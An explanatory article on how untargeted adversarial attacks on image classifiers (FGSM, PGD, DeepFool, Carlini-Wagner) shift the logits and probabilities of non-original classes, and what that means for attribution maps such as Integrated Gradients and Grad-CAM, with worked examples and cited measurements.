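# How adversarial perturbations change the scores of other classes and the explanations of a classifier's decision

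## Class scores, adversarial attacks and attribution maps

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for every label on a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "tiger cat". The label with the highest score is its answer. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the image, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes the answer wrong. The attack is untargeted if any wrong answer counts as success. An attribution map gives every pixel a number for how much it contributed to the score of one label, and people usually view the map as a heat map over the original image.

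Adversarial attacks and attribution maps are studied in separate literatures, one on security and one on explanation, but both draw on how sensitive the class scores are to each pixel. An attacker with access to the network computes these sensitivities to decide how to change the pixels, and many attribution methods display them. Most of the research is on neural networks that classify images, so the definitions below are written for images. They also apply to text, malware and tabular data if "pixel" is replaced with "input feature", though a sentence or a software file needs a different definition of a small change.

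### Logits and probabilities

The last layer of a classifier gives each class $i$ a raw score $z_i$, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the whole set of logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The values $p_i$ each lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, so *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) follows the usual practice of treating $p_i$ as the probability that the input belongs to class $i$. The class with the largest logit also has the largest probability.

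Softmax throws one piece of information away. Add the same number $a$ to every logit, and the probabilities stay exactly where they were:

$$\frac{e^{z_i+a}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+a}} = \frac{e^{a}\,e^{z_i}}{e^{a}\sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_i$$

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The ratio of two probabilities is $p_i/p_j = e^{z_i - z_j}$, regardless of the other logits. A logit of 5 for "dog" is therefore high or low only relative to the logits of the other classes.

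Suppose three classes have logits 5, 3 and 1. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 1.6%, and logits of 105, 103 and 101 would give the same probabilities. If an attack lowers the first logit from 5 to 2 and leaves the other two unchanged, the probabilities become roughly 24%, 67% and 9%. The third class's probability rises more than fivefold although its logit did not change. A finding that "the other classes went up" under attack therefore means little unless it specifies whether logits or probabilities rose.

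The margin is the logit of the original class (the class the model predicts before the attack) minus the highest logit among the other classes. In the example, it falls from 2 to −1. The predicted class changes when the margin crosses zero. Adding a constant to every logit does not change the margin either, because the margin is a difference of logits.

### Adversarial perturbations

In this section, $x$ is the input, $\delta$ is the perturbation and $x+\delta$ is the attacked input. The perturbation is adversarial if it is small and the classifier's answer for $x+\delta$ differs from its answer for $x$. Some papers compare the answer for $x+\delta$ with the correct label instead, which is equivalent when the classifier classifies $x$ correctly.

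Two measures of a perturbation's size are common. The max norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty$, is the largest change to any single pixel value. A limit $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$ lets the attacker change every pixel by up to $\epsilon$. The Euclidean length, $\|\delta\|_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Carlini and Wagner also build an attack for a third measure, the number of pixels changed, and note that none of the three matches human perception perfectly.

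The two common limits on a perturbation's size, Euclidean length and max norm, allow different changes. One of the networks that Carlini and Wagner attack takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 values. If each value is on a scale from 0 to 1, changing every one by 0.01 meets a max-norm limit of 0.01 but has a Euclidean length of about 5.2. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 has a Euclidean length of only 1 but exceeds the same max-norm limit by a factor of 100.

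In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. Let a score be the weighted sum $w^\top x$ of $n$ inputs, and shift every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight. The score then grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The max norm of the perturbation stays at $\epsilon$ however many inputs there are, but its effect grows with their number. For the image size above and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the score grows by nearly $2{,}700m$. Random noise has no such effect, because its contributions tend to cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same kind of perturbation to work, and the success of their simple attack is decent evidence for that.

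An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any class other than the original one. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class and succeeds only if the model predicts that class. Carlini and Wagner consider untargeted attacks weaker and leave them out of their experiments. They describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate alternative to running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the closest result. Untargeted attacks are interesting here because the attacker doesn't choose which classes gain the probability that the original class loses.

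### Four standard attacks

The four attacks that recur in this literature all assume that the attacker can compute gradients through the network.

**The fast gradient sign method (FGSM).** Goodfellow and colleagues take the training loss $J$, usually the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$ of the correct class $y$, and move every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises that loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

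*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also describes a targeted version, which subtracts the step and uses the loss for the chosen wrong class. The attack needs only one gradient computation, and with $\epsilon = 0.25$ it raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier of handwritten digits to 99.9%.

**Projected gradient descent (PGD)** repeats the gradient-sign step with a smaller step size $\alpha$ and, after each step, clips every pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. The attacker usually starts from a random point inside the permitted region. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which made PGD the default test, used as many as 100,000 starting points per image. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports that different starting points lead to similarly high losses, and that the single step of FGSM understates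 how vulnerable a model is.

**DeepFool.** Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, look for the shortest perturbation, in Euclidean length, that changes the answer. At each step the algorithm replaces the network with its linear approximation, estimates the distance to the boundary with every other class $k$ as

$$\frac{|z_k - z_y|}{\|\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y\|_2}$$

and moves to the nearest boundary, repeating until the answer flips; a final stretch of 2% carries the input across. On CaffeNet, a network for the large ImageNet photo collection, the average perturbation was about 0.3% of the length of the image, against 3.5% for an FGSM attack strong enough to fool the model on 90% of images.

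**The Carlini-Wagner attack.** This attack minimises the size of the perturbation and a penalty on the logits together. The original is targeted. In the untargeted form, which appears in *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (2022), the attacker minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\max\!\Big(z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

with all logits taken at $x+\delta$. The penalty is the margin, cut off at $-\kappa$, so $\kappa$ sets how far ahead the wrong class should end up, and a search over $c$ finds the balance that gives the smallest successful perturbation.

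All four attacks lower the original class's score relative to that of at least one other class, but they differ in how much weight they give each of the other classes. They also stop at different points. DeepFool stops just past a decision boundary, where the new class barely leads, while PGD keeps raising the loss as far as its step count and perturbation limit allow. Two attacked images can therefore have the same wrong label but very different class scores.

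### Attribution maps for a named class

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of numbers, one per input feature, each giving that feature's contribution to the prediction. When there are many classes, one must also specify which class's score is being attributed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey that puts the main methods into one notation, uses the logit of a named class $c$. Every class therefore has its own map, including classes the model did not predict.

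*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives an example in which the attribution map changes with the class being explained, even though the network and the photo stay the same. The photo showed several sheep, and the network also gave a score to "cow". The map for "sheep" highlighted the white sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the black one.

**The gradient map** is the simplest method. It assigns to pixel $i$ the derivative

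$$\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i}$$

or its absolute value: how fast the logit of class $c$ changes when that pixel changes a little. The weakness of the method is that a score can depend heavily on a feature and still be flat at the point where one measures. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays there. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the map credits $x$ with nothing, although $x$ is the only input there is.

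**Integrated Gradients** is their remedy. It needs a baseline $b$, an input that stands for the absence of information, often a black image. The method follows the straight line from $b$ to $x$, collects the gradient all the way along, and multiplies by the distance each feature has travelled:

$$\text{IG}_i^c(x) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_c\big(b + t(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In practice a sum over 20 to 300 points replaces the integral. Adding up the contributions of all features gives the total change of $z_c$ along the line, by the chain rule and the fundamental theorem of calculus, and so

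$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i^c(x) = z_c(x) - z_c(b)$$

This property, called completeness, means that the values of the map add up to the score, or to its difference from the score of the baseline. It fixes the total but doesn't establish whether the split between features is right. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function $x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$. The baseline $(0,0)$ gives each feature one half, while the baseline $(1,0)$ gives everything to the second feature. Both maps are complete, but they explain the prediction relative to different baselines.

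The original paper attributes an output between 0 and 1, such as a probability, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) mentions the log-probability as another option. The choice matters because the probability of one class depends on the logits of all classes, so an attribution map for $p_c$ also includes the gradients of every other class's logit.

**Class activation maps** work deeper inside the network. A convolutional network, the standard design for images when these methods appeared, turns a picture into a stack of coarse grids, its feature maps $A^1, A^2, \dots$, each of which responds to some visual pattern at each location. In some networks the last step before softmax is simple: average each grid over its $Z$ positions, then take a weighted sum with class-specific weights $w_k^c$. For these networks the class activation map (CAM) is the same weighted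 sum without the averaging:

$$L^c_{\text{CAM}} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k$$

The average of a class activation map (CAM) over positions is the class score, apart from any constant term, so CAM is complete on the coarse grid up to a fixed scale.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended the idea to networks without that simple last step. They replace the weights with averaged gradients of the logit:

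$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \max\!\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

On a network of the simpler kind, $\alpha_k^c$ equals $w_k^c$ up to a constant factor, and Grad-CAM gives the CAM map with its negative values set to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because they want only features that raise the score of class $c$. They say negative regions probably belong to other categories. Dropping them is sensible for a readable picture, but it also removes evidence about the competition between classes, and Grad-CAM loses completeness as a result. The map is also coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for the networks in the paper, and is then enlarged to the size of the image.

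### Stability, faithfulness and how to test a map

A map is stable if it changes little when the input changes slightly. Sarpong and Commey describe one measure of this, the largest difference between the map at $x$ and the map at any other input within a distance $r$ of $x$. A map is faithful if it identifies the features the model used for the score in question.

An attribution method can be stable without being faithful to the model, and an attack can bring the two properties into conflict. A method that returned the same grey square for every picture would be perfectly stable but explain nothing. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, produces sharp, attractive maps. Sarpong and Commey cite experiments in which these maps stayed much the same after the network's weights were replaced with random numbers.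 An attack changes what the model computes. If the features behind a score have changed, a faithful map must change too, so an unchanged map is a cause for concern.

Agreement with human judgement does not measure faithfulness either. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a photo of a car on a road. If the classifier relied partly on the road to recognise the car, a correct map must highlight the road, but a test that compares the map with a box drawn around the car would give that map a lower score.

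They proposed two tests that need no human annotation:

- The deletion score removes pixels from the image in the order of the map, most important first, and records the probability of the class after each step. If the map found the right pixels, the probability drops quickly, so a small area under the curve is good.
- The insertion score starts from an image without detail and adds pixels in the same order. Here the probability should rise quickly, and a large area is good.

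The deletion and insertion scores both depend on what "removing" a pixel means. Petsiuk and colleagues fill deleted pixels with a constant value, but for insertion they start from a heavily blurred copy of the image, because pixels added to a plain canvas can create evidence of their own. An oval patch, for example, might be mistaken for a balloon. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion. It favors deletion because deletion starts from the real image, while insertion starts far from it. Sundararajan and colleagues had already raised the more basic objection that the classifier's score may fall in such tests simply because a half-erased image looks like nothing in the training data.

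The scores can still be useful, but a good value is only evidence of faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which the method ranked highest by one faithfulness measure often ranked last by another. Both scores, like the map itself, are also based on the probability of one named class, so someone has to decide which class to use for an attacked image.

### What "target class" means

The term "target class" can be confusing because papers on adversarial attacks and papers on attribution maps use it differently. Carlini and Wagner use it for the wrong class that the attacker aims at. Selvaraju and colleagues, and Petsiuk and colleagues, use it for the class whose score the map explains, which is usually the correct class on an ordinary image. Goodfellow and colleagues use "targets" for the true labels in the training data. The statement "the attack lowers the target class's score" can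 therefore be true in one paper's terms and the opposite of the truth in another's. Some authors also use "target class" for the wrong class that scores highest after an untargeted attack.

From here on, the original class $y$ is the class the model predicts before the attack, and the new class $y'$ is the wrong class it predicts afterwards. The other classes are all classes except $y$, so they include $y'$. The remaining classes are all classes except $y$ and $y'$. The explained class $c$ is the class whose score a map explains. "Target" refers only to a wrong class that an attacker chose in advance.

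The subject raises three main questions. When an untargeted attack lowers the original class's score, how do the scores of the new class and all the remaining classes change? How do those changes affect the attribution maps, given that each map belongs to one class and each method uses the scores differently? And can a map of an attacked image still be trusted to show which features the model used for the score it is meant to explain?

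## How an untargeted attack pushes each class score

The loss function determines how strongly an untargeted attack pushes each class's score. Most untargeted attacks raise the cross-entropy of the original class. Softmax divides by a sum over all classes, so this loss depends on every logit and its gradient pushes them all. A short derivation gives the exact size of each push.

### The weight of each class in the gradient

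Putting the softmax formula into the cross-entropy loss gives

$$J = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The term $-z_y$ has derivative −1 with respect to the original class's logit and 0 with respect to any other. The logarithm has derivative $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$ with respect to $z_k$, which is just $p_k$. Together:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_y} = -(1-p_y), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_j} = p_j \quad (j \neq y)$$

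The attacker controls pixels and not logits, so the chain rule has to carry these derivatives back to the input:

$$\nabla_x J = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{j\neq y} p_j\,\nabla_x z_j$$

A step that raises the loss moves the image against the gradient of the original logit and along the gradient of every other logit. The weight of each other class is its current probability. Since all probabilities sum to 1, the weights of the other classes add up to $1-p_y$. As a group they weigh exactly as much as the original class. The same gradient can also be written as a sum of pairs:

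$$\nabla_x J = \sum_{j\neq y} p_j\,(\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y)$$

In the earlier example, the logits were 5, 3 and 1, with probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. If the classes are dog, cat and horse, the weights are −0.133 for dog, +0.117 for cat and +0.016 for horse. Cat gets 88% of the upward weight and horse 12%. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration*, derive the same weights and conclude that untargeted attacks may neglect the other classes.

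The share of one class in the upward weight is

$$\frac{p_j}{1-p_y} = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{i\neq y} e^{z_i}}$$

This is a softmax over the other classes alone. It doesn't depend on the original class's logit, so the split between cat and horse would be 88 to 12 even if the dog logit were 50.

A dog logit of 50 would shrink the gradient, however, because the common factor $1-p_y$ would be close to zero. In exact arithmetic, this hardly matters to FGSM or the max-norm form of PGD, which use only the sign of each pixel's derivative. But Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that when $p_y$ is close enough to 1, a computer's rounding turns the whole gradient into zeros. They show this on a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. The gradient was zero for almost every pixel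 value, and PGD barely worked. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which leaves every prediction unchanged, made the attack far more effective.

Multiplying all the logits by a constant therefore changes the weights. With logits of 50, 30 and 10, the weight on the dog logit would be about two billionths, and nearly all the upward weight would be on the cat logit.

### The attack from start to finish

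The weights depend on the probabilities, so they change as the attack proceeds. Suppose the attack ends with logits of 2 for dog, 6 for cat and 1.5 for horse, and that each logit changes linearly along the way. This is a simplification, but it has some empirical support. Carlini and Wagner measured the target class's logit along the straight path from clean to attacked image, for 1,000 test images of handwritten digits and 1,000 from CIFAR-10, and found that it changed mostly linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

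| Part of the way | Logits (dog, cat, horse) | Probabilities | Weights in the gradient | Cat's share of the upward weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5, 3, 1 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | −0.133, +0.117, +0.016 | 88% |
| One third | 4, 4, 1.17 | 0.486, 0.486, 0.029 | −0.514, +0.486, +0.029 | 94% |
| Two thirds | 3, 5, 1.33 | 0.117, 0.861, 0.022 | −0.883, +0.861, +0.022 | 98% |
| End | 2, 6, 1.5 | 0.018, 0.971, 0.011 | −0.982, +0.971, +0.011 | 99% |

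The runner-up's advantage reinforces itself. As the cat logit rises, cat's probability rises too, so the next step puts more weight on raising the cat logit. A small early lead over horse can therefore grow until cat gets nearly all of the upward weight. Horse could still end up ahead if its logit rose fast enough to overtake cat's, because the weight would then shift to horse.

In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues report a pattern that fits this. For each CIFAR-10 class, they averaged the logits over correctly classified images and ranked the other classes by that average. When an attack changed the predicted class, the new class tended to rank near the top. This is weak evidence for the mechanism because ordinary mistakes on clean images followed the same ranking, so some classes may be easy to confuse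 with or without an attack.

The cross-entropy loss does not stop the attack when the cat score equals the dog score, and the weights are larger after that point. By the end, the gradient is almost exactly $\nabla_x z_{\text{cat}} - \nabla_x z_{\text{dog}}$, so any further steps keep raising the cat score and lowering the dog score. Carlini and Wagner measured similar growth in the gradient of an objective based on cross-entropy, from an average of about $2^{-20}$ at the clean image to $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. Their attacks were targeted, so this is only indirect support for the untargeted case.

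The horse logit rises throughout the attack, from 1 to 1.5, but the probability of horse nearly doubles by the crossing and then falls below where it started. This happens because the softmax denominator, the sum of the exponentials, drops from 171 to 112 as the dog logit falls, then climbs to 415 as the cat logit rises sharply. Anyone who measured only the probabilities before and after would report that the attack suppressed the horse class, even though it raised the horse logit.

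### How the remaining classes move

It's tempting to read the weights as predictions: horse has a weight of +0.016, so its logit should rise a little. But a weight only says how much a class contributes to the direction of the attack. How far its logit then moves is a separate question. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the change in any logit is, to first order,

$$\Delta z_k \approx \nabla_x z_k \cdot \delta$$

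The logit of class $k$ rises if its gradient points the same way as the perturbation, falls if it points the opposite way, and stays put if the two are at right angles. With a small step of size $\eta$ along the cross-entropy gradient, this becomes

$$\Delta z_k \approx \eta\Big[-(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_k\cdot\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{j\neq y} p_j\,\nabla_x z_k\cdot\nabla_x z_j\Big]$$

For a remaining class $k$, only the term $p_k\|\nabla_x z_k\|^2$ in the bracket comes from the class's own weight. The other terms are side effects of lowering the original class's score and raising the scores of the other remaining classes.

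A three-pixel example shows how large the side effects can be. The dog gradient is $(1,0,0)$, the cat gradient is $(0,1,0)$, and we compare three horse gradients, all of length 1. The logits are still 5, 3 and 1, and the changes are per unit of $\eta$.

| Horse gradient | Change in dog | Change in cat | Change in horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0, 1)$ | −0.133 | +0.117 | +0.016 |
| $(-0.6, 0.8, 0)$ | −0.143 | +0.130 | +0.190 |
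| $(0.8, -0.6, 0)$ | −0.120 | +0.108 | −0.161 |

If the horse score depends on a separate pixel, it moves only by its own small push. If it is raised by the same evidence as cat and lowered by the evidence for dog, it rises faster than the cat score, although its weight is about a seventh of cat's. If it shares dog's evidence, it falls almost as if the attack were designed to lower it, and its positive weight has no visible effect. In a real network, the third pattern is plausible for a class that resembles the original one, as one breed of dog resembles another, because the same fur and ears raise both logits.

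Sign-based attacks follow the same rule with a different $\delta$. Under FGSM, the logit of class $k$ changes by $\epsilon$ times the sum of its pixel derivatives, each multiplied by the sign of the perturbation at that pixel. The first-order rule becomes less reliable as the perturbation grows, because the gradients change with the input. An iterative attack recomputes them at each step.

There is also a constraint on all the movements together. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, added up the logits of several standard image networks and found a sum very close to zero for nearly every image. For ResNet-50, a common network with 1,000 classes, the average sum was 0.01 on both clean and attacked images, while the largest single logit on clean images averaged about 17. If the sum stays at zero, whatever the original class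 loses, the other classes gain in total. That doesn't mean the remaining classes gain anything, since the new class can take it all. (The dog, cat and horse logits don't obey the constraint, as they sum to 9 and later 9.5.)

Zhang and colleagues have no firm explanation but suggest training is the cause. Networks usually learn with the same cross-entropy loss, whose weights on the logits add up to zero. When they altered the loss so that the weights no longer added up to zero, the sum of the logits drifted during training and the network failed to converge.

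### Losses that weight the classes differently

Cross-entropy is only one way to make the original class lose. In the starting position of the example, four losses from the literature put the following weights on the logits:

| Loss | Dog | Cat | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.133 | +0.117 | +0.016 |
| Carlini-Wagner margin loss | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Relative cross-entropy | −0.667 | +0.333 | +0.333 |
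| Difference of logits ratio | −0.125 | +0.25 | −0.125 |

The Carlini-Wagner loss involves two classes at a time, the original one and whichever other class currently has the highest logit. If that other class is cat, all of the upward weight is on cat until horse overtakes it, and then the weight moves to horse. Once the new class leads the original by the chosen amount $\kappa$, the weights on both classes drop to zero and only the term for the size of the perturbation remains.

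Zhang and colleagues designed the relative cross-entropy loss to push the original class as far down the ranking as possible. It subtracts from the ordinary loss the average of the losses computed with each of the $K$ classes as the label. The probabilities cancel, so every other class gets the same weight, $1/K$, regardless of its rank.

They also show that these losses are connected by a temperature $T$ that divides all logits before softmax. As $T$ falls, the cross-entropy weights approach those of the margin loss, up to a constant factor, and as $T$ rises, the weights on all other classes approach equality. In the example, cat's share of the upward weight is 99.97% at $T=1/4$, 88% at $T=1$ and 62% at $T=4$.

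The choice has a large effect on the scores, even when it has none on the success rate. Zhang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on 1,000 images with 20 gradient-sign steps and a max-norm limit of 16/255. The margin loss, cross-entropy and relative cross-entropy all fooled the network every time. After the attack, the correct class ranked on average 391st out of 1,000 with the margin loss, 753rd with cross-entropy and 1,000th, dead last, with relative cross-entropy. (Their version of the margin loss has no cut-off, so it keeps pushing after the answer has changed.)

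They also recorded where the new class had ranked before the attack. The average was 21st with the margin loss, 160th with cross-entropy and 571st with relative cross-entropy, the last of which is not far from the average for a random choice among the 1,000 classes. With a smaller limit of 4/255, the first two averages fell to 5th and 75th. A few images whose new class had ranked very low could account for much of these averages. Still, they are a reason to doubt that the runner-up always wins under cross-entropy. The starting weights favour it, but the alignment of the gradients may matter more over many steps.

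The difference of logits ratio is Croce and Hein's answer to the problem of scale. It divides the margin by the gap between the highest and the third-highest logit, and then reverses the sign:

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying all logits by a constant no longer changes the loss, but the denominator also makes the loss push on the third-ranked class. In the example, the loss pushes horse down exactly as hard as it pushes dog down, because widening the gap between first and third place makes cat's deficit smaller relative to that gap. At the end of the attack, with logits of 2, 6 and 1.5, the weight on horse is about +0.20, so the loss now pushes horse up.

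In Croce and Hein's tests on networks trained to resist max-norm attacks, their improved version of PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin loss and 48.5% with the ratio loss. Cross-entropy, the standard loss, therefore gave the weakest attack.

**DeepFool** doesn't climb a loss but heads for the nearest boundary, which need not be the runner-up's. Let the dog and cat gradients be $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. By the distance formula given earlier, the boundary with cat is then $2/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ away. If horse has the gradient $(-1.8, 2.4)$, its boundary is only 1.08 away, despite a gap of 4, because its logit responds so strongly to the pixels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues take the shortest step to that boundary:

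$$\delta = \frac{|z_k - z_y|}{\|\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y\|_2^2}\,(\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y)$$

If the logits were exactly linear, this step would give dog and horse the same score, 4.18. Cat would also rise, from 3 to 3.71, although the formula doesn't include it. On a real network, the algorithm recomputes all distances after each step, so it may start toward one class and end at another.

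A loss that depends on the current ranking can also direct an attack toward a class that can't overtake the correct one. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a single input value and three linear logits. On one side of the original input, the highest other class approaches the correct class but can't overtake it within the permitted range, while on the other side a different class can. The random starting point determines which way an attack with the margin loss moves, so a single attempt fails half the time, and at least one of two attempts succeeds with a probability of 75%.

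Gowal and colleagues then drew a million random three-class linear classifiers of this kind. When an adversarial input existed, the margin attack found one with two attempts in 96.2% of cases, and in 92.4% when only one wrong class was within reach. Attacking each wrong class in turn always works for linear models, and they prove that cross-entropy doesn't have the same guarantee. There is no such proof either way for deep networks.

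Even equal weights don't ensure equal pushes, because the gradients they multiply can differ greatly in length. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) splits the gradient of the margin loss into one part that raises the highest other logit and one that lowers the original logit. When the two parts have opposite signs at a pixel, the larger one determines which way the pixel changes. On four defended CIFAR-10 networks, PGD succeeded more often when it maximized only the highest other logit than when it used the whole margin loss. In one case, moving in the direction that lowered the original logit barely changed the margin, while moving in the opposite direction shifted it sharply in the attack's favor. The attack could succeed there while the original logit rose, as long as another logit rose faster. These networks were unusual, and a conventionally trained one had far less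 imbalance, but they show that an attack can reduce the original class's margin over other classes without lowering its logit.

### The view from the last layer

So far the gradients have been arbitrary vectors, one per class. In most classifiers they have a common source. The last layer takes a list of features $\phi(x)$, which the earlier layers have computed from the image, and scores each class with its own weight vector $w_k$:

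$$z_k = w_k \cdot \phi(x)$$

There may also be a constant term, which makes no difference here. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, ask what an attacker would do who could change the features directly. The gap between a wrong class $y'$ and the original class is $(w_{y'} - w_y)\cdot\phi(x)$, so it depends on the features only along the direction $w_{y'} - w_y$. Any feature change can be split into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles does nothing for the gap, and dropping it makes the change smaller. The best change is therefore

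$$\Delta\phi = \alpha\,(w_{y'} - w_y), \qquad \alpha \ge 0$$

The result assumes that dropping the useless part of the perturbation never breaks the attacker's limits, which is true when the limit is on the perturbation's Euclidean length. It also takes $y'$ as given, so it doesn't predict which class an untargeted attack will reach.

Once the direction is known, the effect on every other logit follows:

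$$\Delta z_k = \alpha\,(w_k\cdot w_{y'} - w_k\cdot w_y)$$

A remaining class's score rises if its weight vector has a larger inner product with the new class's vector than with the original class's. In the worked example, if the dog and cat weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, and $\alpha = 3$, the dog score falls by 3 and the cat score rises by 3, matching the end of the example. The horse score rises by 0.5, as it does there, if the horse vector's inner product with the cat vector exceeds its inner product with the dog vector by $1/6$.

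The cross-entropy gradient with respect to the features is $-(1-p_y)w_y + \sum_{j\neq y} p_j w_j$. When one class $y'$ has most of the probability outside class $y$, this gradient points in nearly the same direction as $w_{y'} - w_y$. But the attacker can change the features only by changing pixels. If $M$ is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels, a small step along the input gradient changes the features by a multiple of $MM^\top$ times the feature gradient. Multiplying by $MM^\top$ can change the direction, so a real attack usually also changes the features in ways that don't affect the gap between the two leading classes but can still change the scores of the others.

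Roth and colleagues checked how well the ideal describes real attacks, mainly on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. PGD changed the features much more than random noise of about the same size did, and the change aligned much better with the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. They use this pattern to detect attacks. Along the line from the clean image through the attacked one, the features moved in the direction of that weight difference at a nearly constant rate over the relevant range. When they extended the line to ten times the length of an untargeted perturbation, the probability of the original class stayed low.

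The remaining logits wouldn't move at all if the weight vectors had equal lengths and equal angles between them, about 96 degrees for ten classes. Every remaining class would then have the same inner product with $w_{y'}$ as with $w_y$, so $\Delta z_k$ would be zero. Weight vectors tend toward this arrangement when a network trains long past the point where it classifies every training image correctly, a phenomenon known as neural collapse. Horse would stay at a logit of 1, and its probability would fall to 0.7% only because the cat logit had risen.

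In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used untargeted PGD to attack networks in which each class's features had gathered around a common average. The attack made the features "leap" from the original class's average to nearly the direction of the new class's average. Su and colleagues stress that this wasn't guaranteed, since the loss only requires the features to move away from the original class. A likely explanation is that the leading class makes up a growing share of the gradient, though they don't test this.

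The features varied more in how far they moved than in which direction. Su and colleagues took these measurements on training images, from datasets with equally many images per class, and the tight grouping of features breaks down on test images. The weight vectors are the same for every image, so equal angles between them would still cancel the effect of an ideal attack on the remaining classes. The logits of those classes could then change only through the part of the feature change that lies outside the direction $w_{y'} - w_y$.

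## What measurements show about the other classes' scores

An attacked image usually ends up in a class that had a high score before the attack. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) made 289,244 adversarial examples from 19,025 ImageNet photos and recorded how each one was classified. The new class was among the clean photo's five highest-scoring classes in 71.1% of cases and among its top three in 59.6%. Because the correct class ranks first, the top five includes only four wrong classes, and a wrong class picked at random would be one of them 0.4% of the time.

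### Which class wins

Ozbulak and colleagues used five convolutional networks and two vision transformers, which split an image into patches and compare every patch with every other. They kept only photos that all seven networks classified correctly, made each adversarial example on one network and then tried it on the others. The attacks, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, were targeted on the source network. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021) describes how the attacker aimed at a random wrong class and tried up to five such classes per photo. On the receiving network, the results count as untargeted, and a success is any wrong answer other than the class the attacker had chosen.

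The attacker never computed a gradient on the receiving network, so the gradient weights that favour the runner-up under cross-entropy can't be the direct cause. More likely, the perturbation still lowers the original class's score on the receiving network but mostly fails to raise the random class's score, so the receiving network's own runner-up ends up with the highest score.

The new class also tends to resemble the original one in meaning. ImageNet sorts its classes into nested groups, and many adversarial examples stayed within the group of the original photo:

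| Group of the original photo | Classes in the group | Stayed in the group | Expected for a random wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Crustaceans | 9 | 46.9% | 0.8% |
| Hoofed mammals | 17 | 44.3% | 1.6% |

Canines have the highest share of errors that stay within the group, but they also make up 130 of the 1,000 classes, so even random errors would often stay among them. Relative to chance, the effect is much stronger in the small groups. Crustaceans were misclassified as other crustaceans nearly 60 times as often as they would be if errors were random. Errors on living things stayed within the group more than errors on man-made objects did.

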